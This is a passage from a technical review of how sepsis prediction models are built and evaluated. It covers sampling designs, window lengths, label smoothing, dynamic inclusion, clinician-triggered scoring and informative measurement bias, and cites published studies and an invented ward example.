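Sampling backwards can make a test too easy and can also produce a worse model. To separate these effects, researchers have to train models on both kinds of sample and test them on the same realistic data. Two early experiments did this, but neither was about sepsis.

Yuan and colleagues predicted childbirth from 2015 American insurance claims. They chose 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December and 30,000 women of similar age and location who did not. For the case-control version, they used one month of claims from three months before the birth, or before a matched date for the controls. For the realistic version, they used every woman's claims from January and predicted whether she would give birth later that year. They trained a recurrent neural network, which reads events in sequence, and a much simpler logistic regression.

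The case-control models scored highest on case-control data and far lower on the January data. Models trained on January data scored in between. The comparison with these models matters most, because predicting from January data is harder for any model. A woman who gave birth in November was not yet pregnant in January, so her claims contained almost no information about the birth. The case-control models had learned to rely on signs of late pregnancy, and without those signs they predicted no birth with high confidence. The models trained on January data gave appropriately uncertain predictions.

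The neural network outperformed logistic regression on the case-control test but did worse on the realistic one. It had learned the signs of late pregnancy better, so its performance fell further when those signs were absent. Yuan and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can compensate for training data that omit most of the path to the outcome. They chose childbirth as an extreme case because a pregnancy begins at a definite moment and then becomes unmistakable in the claims data. The signs of sepsis are vaguer from the start, so the drop in performance may well be smaller.

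Sherman and colleagues used a simple linear model to predict death in hospital for 49,909 adult admissions in the Boston intensive care database, whose records are much like those used to build sepsis models. When they trained and tested the model 24 hours before death or discharge, its AUROC was 0.963. At that point, patients about to go home are easy to tell from patients about to die. The same model did significantly worse when they tested it 12 hours after admission, a time that staff can identify as it happens.

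They then compared training methods for models that make repeated predictions, always testing on samples taken at times counted forward from admission. In a second task, they predicted whether a potassium test would come back low within the next 12 hours.

| Task | Trained forward from admission | Trained backward from the event |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.882 | 0.831 |
| Low potassium | 0.829 | 0.740 |

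Forward sampling performed better in both comparisons, but the backward training set for the mortality task covered far more of the illness than a single fixed time would, because it went back in 24-hour steps to the beginning of the stay. A third model, trained only on samples from 12 hours after admission, scored 0.821 on the same test. Sampling forward from admission was therefore not enough by itself. A model meant to run throughout the stay also needed training samples from throughout the stay.

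The potassium gap probably has causes other than timing. The forward training set had more than four times as many samples as the backward set. For the forward set, Sherman and colleagues also used the patient's previous result as the label when no new one was available, while the backward set used only new results. Forward training may therefore have taught the model to repeat the last known value, which often counted as correct in the test set.

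### The first day and the last day

Schefzik and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison for sepsis. They used the four signs of inflammation that also appear in SEP-1 and summarized them over 24 hours for each of 415 injured patients, 143 of whom developed sepsis. In one task, the 24 hours began at admission to intensive care, and the model predicted whether sepsis would develop at any later time in the stay. In the other, the 24 hours ended at onset.

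The best AUROC was 0.693 for the first day and 0.816 for the last day before onset. On the first day, patients who later became septic showed an average of 43% of the four signs at any given minute, compared with 33% for the other patients. In the last 24 hours before onset, the averages were 53% and 32%. White cell count was of little or no use to the models on the first day, but all four signs contributed just before onset.

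The two tasks also used different controls. The first-day controls were the 272 patients who never developed sepsis. For the other task, Schefzik and colleagues compared each septic patient with everyone who had stayed in intensive care at least as long, including patients who became septic later. They defined onset as the first order of an antibacterial drug for sepsis, so the final 24 hours probably contain the signs that prompted the order. The gap of 0.12 therefore can't be attributed to closeness to onset alone. Still, the first-day model is the only one of the two that a hospital could run as its developers tested it.

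Starting from admission has its own drawback. Schefzik and colleagues had to exclude patients who became septic within the first 24 hours. *Early prediction of sepsis in the ICU* (2026) also used data from the first 24 hours, and it warns that this can leave out the patients who deteriorate fastest. It calls this immortal time bias, because nobody in the study can have the outcome during that first day. The results were similar when it relaxed this restriction.

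### The SEPSI Score

Developers still sample backwards from onset. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Early Prediction* (Thiboud, François and colleagues, 2025) presents the SEPSI Score, a model for all departments of a hospital in Valenciennes, France. For septic patients, its developers used vital signs and laboratory results from the three hours ending at onset, in effect a fixed time to onset of zero. For controls, they drew a random time, weighted towards the start of the stay to imitate the timing of real onsets.

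On 5,270 later stays, 121 of them with sepsis, the SEPSI Score's AUROC was 0.992, and the plain SOFA score's was 0.944. Onset was defined as the first 2-point rise in SOFA, and the model's inputs included most of SOFA's components, so the test largely measured whether the model could recognize a SOFA rise that had just happened. The SEPSI Score's AUROC three hours before onset, which is the result relevant to early warning, was 0.74. SOFA's was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

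The reported PPV of 61% also depends on the framing, because each control was scored only once, at a randomly chosen moment. About 1.3% of controls, or 67 patients, had a false alarm at that moment. The typical control stayed almost six days, so a hospital that ran the model every hour would score that patient about 140 times. Each score could be a false alarm, so PPV on the ward would almost certainly be lower.

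Thiboud and colleagues acknowledge that the training and validation settings "are favorable to the ML model", because they chose windows at onset for septic patients and random windows for everyone else. They also report that, of the 44 cases that arose in hospital, the model detected about half at least 48 hours before the onset time set by a physician. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how many non-septic patients would have triggered an alert over a similar period.

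### Where the design is useful

Lining patients up by onset helps researchers study how sepsis develops. If one patient falls ill on day two and another on day nine, averaging their records by time since admission would blur any common pattern. Counting back from onset can show which signals change first and how many hours before onset a model can detect anything. Moor and colleagues consider this information valuable. Sherman and colleagues accept that models trained this way can help uncover how measurements relate to an outcome, even though the models' predictions are biased.

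Saving money is a weaker reason to use a case-control design than it used to be. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2019), in *A plea to stop using the case‐control design in retrospective database studies*, explain that researchers developed the design for when data on each person were expensive to collect. Their paper is about the side effects of drugs, but the same applies to hospital records. The hospital has already stored every patient's pulse and blood results, so leaving out most patients saves little and makes the estimates less precise. The design still saves money when each additional patient adds expense, for instance when a laboratory must measure a new protein in frozen blood or a physician must review each chart.

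A developer who can use only one sample per patient can reduce temporal bias by counting back a different, random number of hours from the outcome for each patient. Yuan and colleagues recommend this, provided that the longest look-back and the observation window together cover the whole transition from health to disease. The length of that transition is uncertain for sepsis. The newborn study found no published definition of it and used 48 hours, partly because earlier work suggested that bacteria in a blood culture become detectable within two days.

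## Sliding windows and the choice of window lengths

An alert system scores each patient repeatedly, before anyone knows whether or when sepsis will begin. A *sliding window* framing matches this by taking training samples at regular intervals throughout each stay. The samples therefore include ordinary hours as well as the hours just before onset, and the developer doesn't have to invent an onset time for patients who never had one.

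### The algorithm

For each stay, the program works through four steps:

1. Set the prediction time t to the first hour that has a full observation window behind it.
2. Cut out the data in the observation window that ends at t.
3. Label the sample positive if onset falls within the prediction window, and negative if it doesn't.
4. Move t forward by the window shift and repeat. Stop at onset, or when the prediction window would run past the end of the stay.

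Ou and Li (2026), in *SepsisLens*, give the labelling rule as a formula. If τ is the onset time and h is the length of the prediction window, then

y = 1 if t < τ ≤ t + h, and y = 0 otherwise.

Patients who never develop sepsis have τ = ∞, which makes all their samples negative.

On the invented ward, with a 6-hour shift and 12-hour windows, the septic patient has two positive samples, at hours 30 and 36, and three earlier negative ones. The fifteen other patients each add 17 negatives. The training set therefore has 2 positives and 258 negatives, a ratio of 1 to 129, compared with 1 to 15 under the fixed-time framing. Random guessing would now score an AUPRC of about 0.008.

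The number of positives from a septic stay is roughly the length of the prediction window divided by the shift. If the model made a prediction every hour, the septic patient would contribute 12 positives instead of 2, but the negatives would grow almost as fast, to 1,471, for a ratio of 1 to 123. A shorter shift therefore produces more samples, but positives remain nearly as rare.

Real datasets have the same imbalance. *Multi-Subset Approach to Early Sepsis Prediction* (Ewig, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses data from 2,802 injured patients in intensive care. Sepsis developed in 17% of them, but only about 1.84% of the hourly records had a sepsis label. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,417,043 hourly samples from 123,413 intensive care stays. Sepsis occurred in 4.6% of the stays. If each of those stays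 supplied six positive hours, about one sample in 190 would be positive.

The program stops at onset because later samples would reward the model for recognizing sepsis that has already begun. Some patients already have sepsis when their record starts. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026), which uses the PhysioNet challenge data, excludes 426 stays whose labels were positive from the first recorded hour, because they have no identifiable onset.

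The rule for the end of the stay has a small flaw. For a patient who goes home at hour 120, it drops all predictions after hour 108, but a model in use would keep scoring because nobody on the ward knows at hour 109 when the patient will leave. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals* keeps those last hours and labels them negative if the record shows no onset. A patient who falls ill at home two hours after discharge therefore counts as negative.

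### Many samples from few patients

Neighbouring samples from the same patient overlap, and with a 12-hour observation window and a 1-hour shift, they share eleven hours out of twelve. A standard formula gives a sense of how much this matters. If a patient supplies m samples and any two of them have correlation ρ, then for estimating an average they are worth

m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent samples. With m = 17 and ρ = 0.5, the 17 samples are worth about 1.9. The 5,638 septic stays in the data of Nercessian and colleagues are therefore a better guide to how much the model can learn about sepsis than the 6.4 million samples. A developer who calculates a confidence interval as if all the samples were independent will get one that is much too narrow. Resampling whole patients avoids this error.

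Long stays also dominate the data. Under the ward's settings, a patient who goes home after 36 hours supplies 3 samples and a patient who stays 30 days supplies 117, or 39 times as many. The algorithm therefore learns mostly what long-stay patients look like, and the AUROC mostly measures how well the model ranks their hours. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* limits this by taking no more than 20 negative hours from each stay. A developer could also weight the samples so that every patient counts equally. But a model that runs around the clock will make most of its predictions for long-stay patients, so a test of its alert burden should include all of their hours.

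Overlap also makes it easy to overestimate a model's performance. If the developer shuffles all the samples and sets aside a random fifth for testing, the septic patient's hour-30 sample may end up in the training set and the hour-36 sample in the test set. The two share six hours of data and have the same label, so the model can score well by recognizing the patient. The training set may also contain later hours from a test patient, along with their labels. Albu and colleagues call this a test-train leak and recommend separating the two sets before any other preparation. The developer should put all of a patient's hospital stays in the same set.

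### Models that score every step

Many algorithms treat each sample as a separate row of numbers, such as the average pulse and the highest temperature in the window. Recurrent neural networks, a type of sequence model, instead process the record in order, updating an internal summary and producing a score at each step. Their observation window can grow from admission onwards, and the developer doesn't have to decide how to summarize it.

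The recent model in *SepsisLens* reads up to 96 hourly steps of 31 variables and gives three scores each hour, for sepsis onset within 3, 6 and 12 hours. On 6,578 test admissions in Boston, its AUROC for the 6-hour window was 0.939. At the chosen threshold, it raised at least one alert before onset in 83% of septic stays. In stays without sepsis, its score was above the threshold for an average of 4.6% of the time, or about one hour a day.

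Some developers use the patient's final outcome as the label for every step, so the model predicts whether sepsis will occur at any time in the stay. On the invented ward, all five of the septic patient's samples become positive, and the ratio rises to 1 to 51. The hour-12 sample is now positive even though onset is 28 hours away and the patient's organs are working normally. An algorithm can't find signs of sepsis in that sample, but it can find lasting risk factors, such as age or a recent operation. The model may help staff decide which patients to watch, but it is of little use for predicting when those patients will fall ill.

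### How much history to include

A short observation window may hide a change in a patient's condition. Suppose a septic patient's creatinine was 0.9 mg/dl at hour 4 and 1.5 mg/dl at hour 28. At hour 30, a 12-hour window contains only the second result, so the model can't distinguish a newly failing kidney from one that has worked poorly for years. A window that reaches back to admission contains both results.

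But a longer window can hide a recent change. If a patient's heart rate is 80 for eleven hours and 120 for the twelfth, the 12-hour average is 83, while the average for the last two hours is 100. Older data also give the algorithm more inputs, and with few septic patients it will find chance patterns in them.

Ewig and colleagues tested whether recent trends help by adding hour-to-hour changes and summary statistics from a 6-hour window to a model that predicts six hours ahead. The AUROC for sepsis rose from 0.750 to 0.791, but the AUROC for septic shock fell from 0.920 to 0.878. They suggest that shock comes on suddenly and so depends more on the patient's latest condition.

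In most experiments that vary only the observation window, a longer window improves performance. For sepsis, *CSRA* (2026) reports that performance consistently weakens as the window shrinks. *Real-time prediction of HFNC treatment failure in acute hypoxemic respiratory failure*, a study of patients on high-flow oxygen, kept the prediction window at 4 hours and lengthened the observation window from 1 hour to 12. The AUROC rose by 0.03 for logistic regression and by 0.114 for a combination of several algorithms, so the gain depends on whether the algorithm can use the extra data.

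The gain from a longer history also depends on the outcome being predicted. *Actionwave* (2026) tests models on the continuous traces from bedside monitors. Lengthening the history from 5 to 60 minutes raised the AUROC for low blood pressure from 0.689 to 0.727, but slightly lowered it for falling oxygen levels, from 0.635 to 0.625. In STRIDE, eight hours of data worked at least as well as 48.

Data from before intensive care may be especially useful. When Ou and Li removed up to 24 hours of it, their model's AUROC fell from 0.939 to 0.909. At a fixed threshold, the median time from first alert to onset fell from 7.2 hours to 1.8 hours. Part of the drop in warning time may be because a model that starts at ICU admission can't raise an alert before then.

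Requiring a long history makes a model less useful for new patients. *Early prediction of onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting* (2024) describes a test on 50,014 hospital encounters, 11,479 of which had only one hour of data. Nearly 40% of the data came from patients with less than five hours on record, too little to calculate the model's window statistics. The developers attribute a 10% drop in performance to these short records.

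A developer can avoid requiring a minimum history by carrying each patient's last known result forward until a new one arrives. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals* tested this on predictions of sepsis onset within 12 hours, with no patient in both the training and test sets. The AUROC was 0.740 with results carried forward and 0.694 without.

### Time to act

A lead window gives staff time to act, but it also removes the positive samples that are easiest to classify. On the invented ward, a 6-hour lead window makes the samples at hours 24 and 30 positive instead of those at 30 and 36. This replaces a sample that contains both of the patient's SOFA points with one that contains neither, so the algorithm has to learn from earlier, weaker signs.

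*Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* tested models that predict death in intensive care, without retraining them, at progressively earlier points before death or discharge. On Boston data, the AUROC fell from 0.965 at the end of the stay to 0.938 six hours earlier and 0.789 three days earlier. The patients changed too, because only long stays reach back three days, and the number of eligible stays fell from 6,232 to 2,183. *CSRA* also reports a gradual decline in performance for sepsis. In *Actionwave*, the AUROC for sepsis dipped at a 4-hour gap and then recovered, which looks more like noise than a property of the disease.

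To predict sepsis 6 hours ahead, Ewig and colleagues first estimated its probability one, two, three, four and five hours ahead, then gave those estimates to the 6-hour model as extra inputs. This raised the AUROC from 0.607 to 0.791 when the model used vital signs and background data, but lowered it from 0.772 to 0.618 when the model also used laboratory results and a running record of treatment. The intermediate estimates come from measurements the model already has, so they can't replace the missing six hours of observation. They may help an algorithm organize its data, but the second result suggests that this benefit depends on the other inputs.

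A model can also give early warnings without a lead window. Ou and Li used none, and the median time from first alert to onset was 5.6 hours among the septic stays their model detected. On an older release of the Boston data, the median was 6.3 hours. This is longer than the 6-hour prediction window because they counted a stay as detected if an alert came at any time before onset, even though an alert eight hours before onset is an error under the 6-hour label.

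A lead window also leaves a gap in what the model learns. If the developer labels the hour-36 sample negative, the model learns that a patient with two failing organs is safe. Discarding the sample avoids that mistake, but the hospital will still run the model at hour 36, on a kind of patient that was not in the training data.

### How far ahead to predict

Lengthening the prediction window makes positives more common. The table shows the effect on the invented ward, with no lead window and the other settings unchanged.

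| Prediction window | Positives | Negatives | Ratio | Earliest positive sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1 | 274 | 1 to 274 | 4 hours before onset |
| 12 hours | 2 | 258 | 1 to 129 | 10 hours before onset |
| 24 hours | 4 | 226 | 1 to 57 | 22 hours before onset |
| 48 hours | 5 | 165 | 1 to 33 | 28 hours before onset |

The added positives come from earlier in the illness. With a 48-hour window, the positive group includes the same patient at hour 12, with normal organ function, and at hour 36, with failing kidneys and liver. The algorithm learns what these hours have in common, which may be the patient's age or medical history more than any sign of sepsis.

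*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction* isolated the effect of window length by keeping one model fixed and changing only the period in which a death counted as positive. The AUROC was 0.937 for death within 48 hours, 0.913 within 7 days and 0.897 within 30 days. The share of positives rose from 3.5% at 48 hours to 10.6% at 30 days. Models trained separately for each period had a higher AUPRC at 30 days than at 48 hours (0.581 against 0.546) but a lower AUROC. A developer who reported only the AUPRC might conclude that the longer window was easier to predict.

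*A machine learning approach for predicting 72-hour mortality of hypothermic patients* tested 20 combinations of observation and prediction windows. The AUROC rose with a longer observation window and fell with a longer prediction window. The outcome was death, and sepsis may behave differently, but the decline has a general cause. A longer prediction window adds positive cases, and many of those patients don't look ill yet.

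### The edge of the window

With a 12-hour prediction window, a sample taken 11.9 hours before onset is labeled positive and one taken 12.1 hours before onset is labeled negative. The patient's condition is almost identical at those two times, but the model is trained to give them opposite answers. The cutoff is even less meaningful for sepsis, because different definitions of onset can place the same patient's onset several hours apart.

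Yèche, Pace and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Label Smoothing for Early Event Prediction*, studied this problem for two other outcomes, circulatory failure within 12 hours and death within 24 hours. A standard model caught most of the positive samples close to the event but fewer near the far edge of the window. Yèche and colleagues argue that missing these earlier samples is less dangerous than missing an event that is about to happen.

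Their remedy is to replace the sudden jump with a label that rises gradually as the event approaches. For a 12-hour window, they start the rise 24 hours before the event. If s is the number of hours until the event, their formula works out as

q(s) = [e^(−γs) − e^(−24γ)] / [1 − e^(−24γ)]

for s between 0 and 24. The label is 0 at 24 hours and 1 at the event, and γ sets how steeply it rises. With γ = 0.1, it is 0.235 at 11.9 hours and 0.228 at 12.1 hours, where the ordinary labels would be 1 and 0. Two hours before the event, it is 0.80.

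With the alert threshold set so that half of each method's positive predictions were correct, smoothing raised the share of circulatory failure events caught from 82.8% to 92.5%. The best existing method for this kind of task, which trains on several prediction windows at once, caught 85.2%. The model trained with smoothing missed 152 of the 2,045 events, about half the 303 that this method missed. It caught the additional events an average of 104 minutes in advance.

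The gain for death was much smaller, from 69.7% to 71.8%. The AUPRC rose only slightly for both outcomes, and predictions near the old edge became a little worse, by design. For respiratory failure, the labels were so ambiguous that every method performed close to chance. The same problem could affect sepsis prediction, because smoothing can soften the edge of the window but can't correct an onset time that is wrong by half a day.

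Smoothing also means that the score no longer estimates the probability of an event within 12 hours, because the model trains on values such as 0.23 instead of the original labels of 1 or 0. A hospital that wants to show doctors a percentage would have to recalibrate the model against the original labels.

### A puzzle in the pooled results

In most experiments that change one window length at a time, nearer events are easier to predict. A large review, *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026), appears to show the opposite. It pooled results from 34 studies. The average AUROC was 0.894 in the 8 studies that predicted sepsis up to 4 hours ahead and 0.926 in the 22 that predicted it further ahead. The window was unclear in the other 4.

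The difference may be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals (0.829 to 0.936 and 0.897 to 0.948) overlap and Lee and colleagues chose the 4-hour cutoff after planning the study. They call the comparison exploratory and say it doesn't establish that either group is better.

Even a clear difference between the groups would be hard to attribute to the window. Two studies in the longer-window group used the same public dataset of 40,336 patients and the same 6-hour window, but one reported an AUROC of 0.980 and the other 0.892. That 0.088 gap is nearly three times the gap between the two groups. Scores also vary between datasets for a single model. With a 6-hour window, the *SepsisLens* model scored 0.939 on one release of the Boston data and 0.996 on an older release, which Ou and Li describe as unusually easy.

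The short-window studies were also more likely to take place entirely in intensive care (six of eight, against 10 of the 22 others), where separating septic patients from others should be harder because everyone is very ill. But this difference in setting probably isn't the main explanation, because the simple average AUROC among the longer-window studies is about 0.91 both inside and outside intensive care. The short-window studies also more often used external or prospective tests (three of eight, against five of 22), which tend to be harder than testing a model on data from its own hospital.

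The review also had to combine windows that mean different things. A study with a "48-hour window" may predict whether sepsis will begin at any time in the next 48 hours, so its positives can include patients one hour from onset. Another may test its model exactly 48 hours before onset, which is much harder. Papers use the word "horizon" for both. In *Temporal Sepsis Modeling* (2026) it means how long before onset the model makes its prediction, while in *SepsisLens* it means the length of the prediction window. Some of the values in the review, such as 3.6 and 3.7 hours, look like measured warning times rather than lengths that a developer chose.

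To isolate the effect of window length, researchers have to keep the patients, onset rule, inputs and algorithm the same. They also have to test every window only on patients who are eligible for the longest one, because the shorter windows would otherwise include patients whom the longest leaves out.

### Prediction and detection

A set of sliding windows mixes two tasks. Ten hours before onset, the model has to predict an illness that may not be visible yet, while in the last hour it may only have to detect organ failure that the laboratory has already measured. A single AUROC covers both tasks, so excellent performance on the late samples can offset poor performance on the early ones.

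González Garcés, Valencia García and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection in intensive care*, reviewed 37 studies and tried to separate prospective prediction from detection near onset. A smaller group of studies gave too little information about timing to classify. Many models described as early prediction used signs that appear close to onset, or took as inputs scores such as SOFA that measure existing organ failure.

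Reporting results by time to onset shows the difference. *Accurate prediction of sepsis from pediatric emergency department to PICU* gives the AUROC for each of the 12 hours before diagnosis in children. One of its two models had its highest AUROC, 0.915, at the hour of diagnosis, too late for advance warning. The other was slightly worse close to diagnosis but still had an AUROC above 0.80 more than ten hours before it, so it may be more useful for early warning.

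A window that slides forward can still produce samples from after onset. Düsing and Cimiano (2025), in *Improving Early Sepsis Onset Prediction Through Federated Learning*, trained a model across seven intensive care units that did not pool their records. Its predictions range from 25 hours ahead to 1 hour ahead, measured to hour 30 after admission to the unit rather than to onset. The first 6-hour observation window leaves 25 hours until hour 30, and each later window leaves one hour less. Every window from the same patient has the same label, positive if the patient developed sepsis at any time in the first 30 hours.

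If a patient becomes septic at hour 8, the sample at hour 29 is positive and counts as a 1-hour prediction, although onset was 21 hours earlier. The paper describes no step that removes windows after onset, and the inputs include the SOFA score. If sepsis began as early in the stay in this paper's data as in the data that Rosnati and Fortuin used, most of the positive samples came from patients who already had sepsis.

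The model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, rose from about 0.75 with 25 hours left to about 0.79 with less than 12. Düsing and Cimiano attribute this to nearer events usually being easier to predict. The increase could also have occurred because more of the positive patients were already septic by the later windows.

Their choice of patients also depends on information from the future. They excluded everyone who spent less than 30 hours in intensive care, including patients who died or recovered quickly. A hospital can't apply that rule when the model gives its first score, because nobody knows then which patients will still be in the unit at hour 30.

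## Dynamic inclusion and prediction on clinical demand

If ten of the patients on the invented ward have normal organ function throughout their stay, 170 of the sliding window's 258 negatives come from them. A developer can avoid many of these uneventful samples, while still moving the window forward in time, by changing which moments are sampled. *Dynamic inclusion* starts sampling only once a patient meets a criterion, such as a first sign of organ dysfunction. Prediction *on clinical demand* takes a sample only when staff assess the patient. Both rules rely on events that staff can see as they happen, so a hospital can apply them at the bedside.

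Lauritsen and colleagues tried both approaches. Of the 19 earlier models for sepsis or septic shock that they classified, one used a modified form of prediction on clinical demand and none used dynamic inclusion.

### Starting at the first SOFA point

In the Danish study, sampling began when a patient's SOFA score first rose above 0, then continued every 6 hours as in an ordinary sliding window. Suppose the septic patient's blood pressure drops briefly at hour 22, enough to score one point. Suppose also that five of the other fifteen patients already have a point on admission, perhaps from chronic kidney disease, and the remaining ten stay at 0. The septic patient now supplies samples at hours 24, 30 and 36, the first negative and the others positive. The five patients with a point on admission supply 17 negatives each, as before, and the other ten supply none. That leaves 2 positives and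 86 negatives, a ratio of 1 to 43 instead of 1 to 129.

In the Danish records, the rule only changed the ratio from 1:750 to 1:483, perhaps because many patients had a SOFA point early in their stay.

The SOFA criterion has already separated most well patients from sick ones, so the model has to learn the harder task of distinguishing a patient who is becoming septic from patients with failing kidneys, weak hearts or low platelets for other reasons.

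Suppose again that an alarm fires for 60% of positive samples and 5% of negative ones, and that the 5% is an average of 2% among the 172 negatives that dynamic inclusion removes and 11% among the 86 that it keeps. On the smaller dataset, the alarm's false positive rate is 11%, so its AUROC is lower. Its PPV rises from about 8% to 11%, but the ward's expected false alarms fall only from 13 to between 9 and 10. Removing two thirds of the negatives eliminates only about a quarter of the false alarms because the alarm rarely fired on the removed samples.

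A hospital has to run the resulting model under the same rule. If the hospital scores everyone, it will apply the model to patients with a SOFA score of 0, who were not in the training data.

### Cases the criterion misses

Lauritsen and colleagues describe dynamic inclusion as a way to drop samples known to be negative without losing true positives. This works for the invented patient but may not work for others. A patient with a SOFA score of 0 may still develop sepsis within 12 hours. If the score jumps from 0 to 2 at hour 34, and the developer counts that rise as onset, the program takes no samples before onset and the data omit the case.

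Late tests can have the same effect. Suppose nobody records the septic patient's drop in blood pressure at hour 22, and the laboratory first measures creatinine at hour 34 instead of hour 28. The patient then supplies one positive sample, at hour 36, instead of two. If the first blood test comes with the culture at hour 40, the patient supplies none. An evaluation that uses the same inclusion rule won't count this patient as a missed case, so it will overstate the share of septic patients the alert system catches. The developer can correct this by counting as a miss every septic stay that never met the rule.

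Evidence from children suggests that such misses can be common. The Phoenix Sepsis Score grades organ dysfunction in children, and a score of 2 or more with suspected infection counts as sepsis. *External Validation of the Phoenix Sepsis Score in Children* reports on 6,232 children with suspected sepsis. Only 33 of the 60 who died in hospital met the Phoenix criteria. More than 85% of the children had no data on blood clotting, which is part of the score. A threshold of one point would presumably have missed fewer of the children who died, but it would still have depended on someone ordering the tests.

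### Sampling when staff assess the patient

For prediction on clinical demand, Lauritsen and colleagues took one sample each time staff recorded an early warning score. Physicians set the frequency of these assessments for each patient every day, so the interval between samples varied. The observation and prediction windows were still 12 hours long.

On the invented ward, suppose nurses assess the septic patient at hours 13, 21, 29, 33 and 37, and each of the other fifteen patients ten times. Onset at hour 40 falls within 12 hours of the last three assessments, so the septic patient supplies 3 positives and 2 negatives. The other patients supply 150 negatives. The ratio of positives to negatives is 3 to 152, or about 1 to 51.

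Nearly every sample now has a full set of vital signs, because taking them creates the sample. The table gives the share of Danish samples with a missing value under each framing.

| Missing value | Sliding window | Dynamic inclusion | On clinical demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 36.6% | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| Temperature | 42.6% | 40.5% | 5.9% |
| Change in heart rate | 80.9% | 78.3% | 26.8% |

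The last row may matter most. Calculating a change requires a reading in each half of the 12-hour observation window, and most sliding-window samples didn't have both. Laboratory tests are scheduled separately from assessments, so an assessment doesn't guarantee a recent creatinine result.

How often staff assess a patient also affects how many positives the developer gets. If the nurses had assessed the septic patient every 12 hours, at hours 13, 25 and 37, only the last assessment would have produced a positive, and the ratio would have been 1 to 152, even with the same illness. The extra positives came from staff assessing the patient more often because they were worried.

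### Informative measurement

A measurement is *informative* if knowing that it was taken, or when, helps predict the outcome regardless of the result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. The presence of an order was associated with three-year survival for 233 of 272 laboratory tests. The timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests for which they compared the two.

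*Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that hospital staff usually draw blood early in the morning so that results are ready for the ward round. A test at another hour often means that the patient looked unwell. The review also describes how glucose levels in critically ill patients seemed to follow a daily rhythm, which researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work found that more frequent sampling of sicker patients had caused at least part of the pattern. Prediction on clinical demand likewise gives closely watched patients extra weight in a training set.

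Including only patients with plenty of data also favours sicker patients. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia in *Hidden in plain sight*. Patients in the fourth class of a standard scale of physical health had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in the first, healthiest class.

The frequency of bedside checks can predict deterioration about as well as the readings do. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) used records from 63,285 American intensive care patients to predict death or cardiac arrest. An early warning score had an AUROC of 0.67, and so did a model that used only how often nurses had recorded each kind of observation. Combining the two raised the AUROC to 0.71. Patients who deteriorated had their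 heart rate recorded 37.5 times on average, compared with 24.7 times for the others. But the data came from the period 36 to 12 hours before death, arrest or discharge. Nurses may have checked the comparison patients less often because they were about to leave, so the difference could be smaller on an ordinary day.

*Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* measured how much clinical values improve sepsis prediction when a model already has timing information. The task was to predict onset within the next 12 hours in intensive care. The number of hours since admission alone gave an AUROC of 0.728. Adding counts of recent measurements, without their results, raised it to 0.761, and adding the results raised it only to 0.779. The results came from the current hour alone, so including trends might improve predictions more. Even so, a sepsis model with an AUROC of 0.76 may be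 using almost no information about the patient's physiology.

Under a sliding window, the absence of a recent reading can suggest that nobody was concerned. Prediction on clinical demand largely removes that clue, since nearly every sample has a reading, but the model may still infer how often staff took readings. At hour 37, the septic patient's observation window contains three assessments, while another patient's usually contains one. Yang and colleagues point out that deleting doctors' orders from the inputs doesn't solve this, because suspicion also prompts staff to measure vital signs. These inputs are available at the prediction time, so using them isn't a temporal leak, but they may be missing for a patient whose decline nobody has noticed yet.

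### Who gets a score, and when

The practical argument for prediction on clinical demand is that a nurse is already with the patient when the score arrives and can act on it. It would also reduce the number of scores in the invented ward from 260 to 155, so an alarm with a 5% false positive rate would cause about 8 false alarms instead of 13. Lauritsen and colleagues stress that the event chosen to trigger predictions strongly affects how soon staff tire of false alarms.

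An obvious objection is that patients nobody checks get no score. *Temporal patterns in vital sign recording within and across general hospital wards* (Noë, Bullock and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 244,131 observations from eight Welsh wards. Only 4.07% took place between midnight and 5 a.m., about a fifth of the day. Nurses mostly took observations in two to four rounds a day, and moved individual checks earlier or later to fit. Depending on the ward, between 50% and 75% of observations were on time, and about 20,000 scheduled observations across the wards never happened. A patient who begins to deteriorate at 1 a.m. might therefore have no new score until the morning round.

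Noë and colleagues found no significant bunching of checks among patients already known to be ill (an early warning score of 3 or more), so the gap mainly affects patients who looked well at the last check. An early warning score can't always shorten the gap, because some patients deteriorate without abnormal vital signs. *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* cites a figure of 59% for the share of deteriorations with abnormal vital signs. *Motif discovery in hospital ward vital signs observation networks* reviews research that attributes missed or incomplete observations partly to staffing levels and shift lengths, which are unrelated to how ill a patient is.

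Running the model on a timer would only partly fix this. If nobody has measured the patient's vital signs since 9 p.m., a score at 3 a.m. uses the same values as the last one, and only a new laboratory result could change it much. The hospital would need more measurements as well as more predictions to detect the deterioration.

Another objection is that the samples reflect any inequality in how staff treat patients. *Racial differences in laboratory testing* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and White emergency patients at hospitals in Boston and Michigan, matched on age, sex, main complaint and triage score. In Boston, 10.3% of White patients had a blood culture, compared with 9.5% of Black patients. White patients were also more likely to have a blood count or a metabolic panel, by 1.5 to 2 percentage points across the two hospitals. Black patients were more likely to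 have a troponin test, which detects heart damage. The study could not determine why the rates differed.

These differences are small, but they can affect the data at several points. The blood count and metabolic panel supply platelets and creatinine, which help determine when dynamic inclusion starts, and the culture is part of the Sepsis-3 label. An untested patient may therefore enter the data late or never count as a case. Chang and colleagues did not examine how often nurses took vital signs, so their results don't show whether prediction on clinical demand would also make the number of scores unequal. Differences in testing affect a sliding window too, since its labels and inputs come from the same tests.

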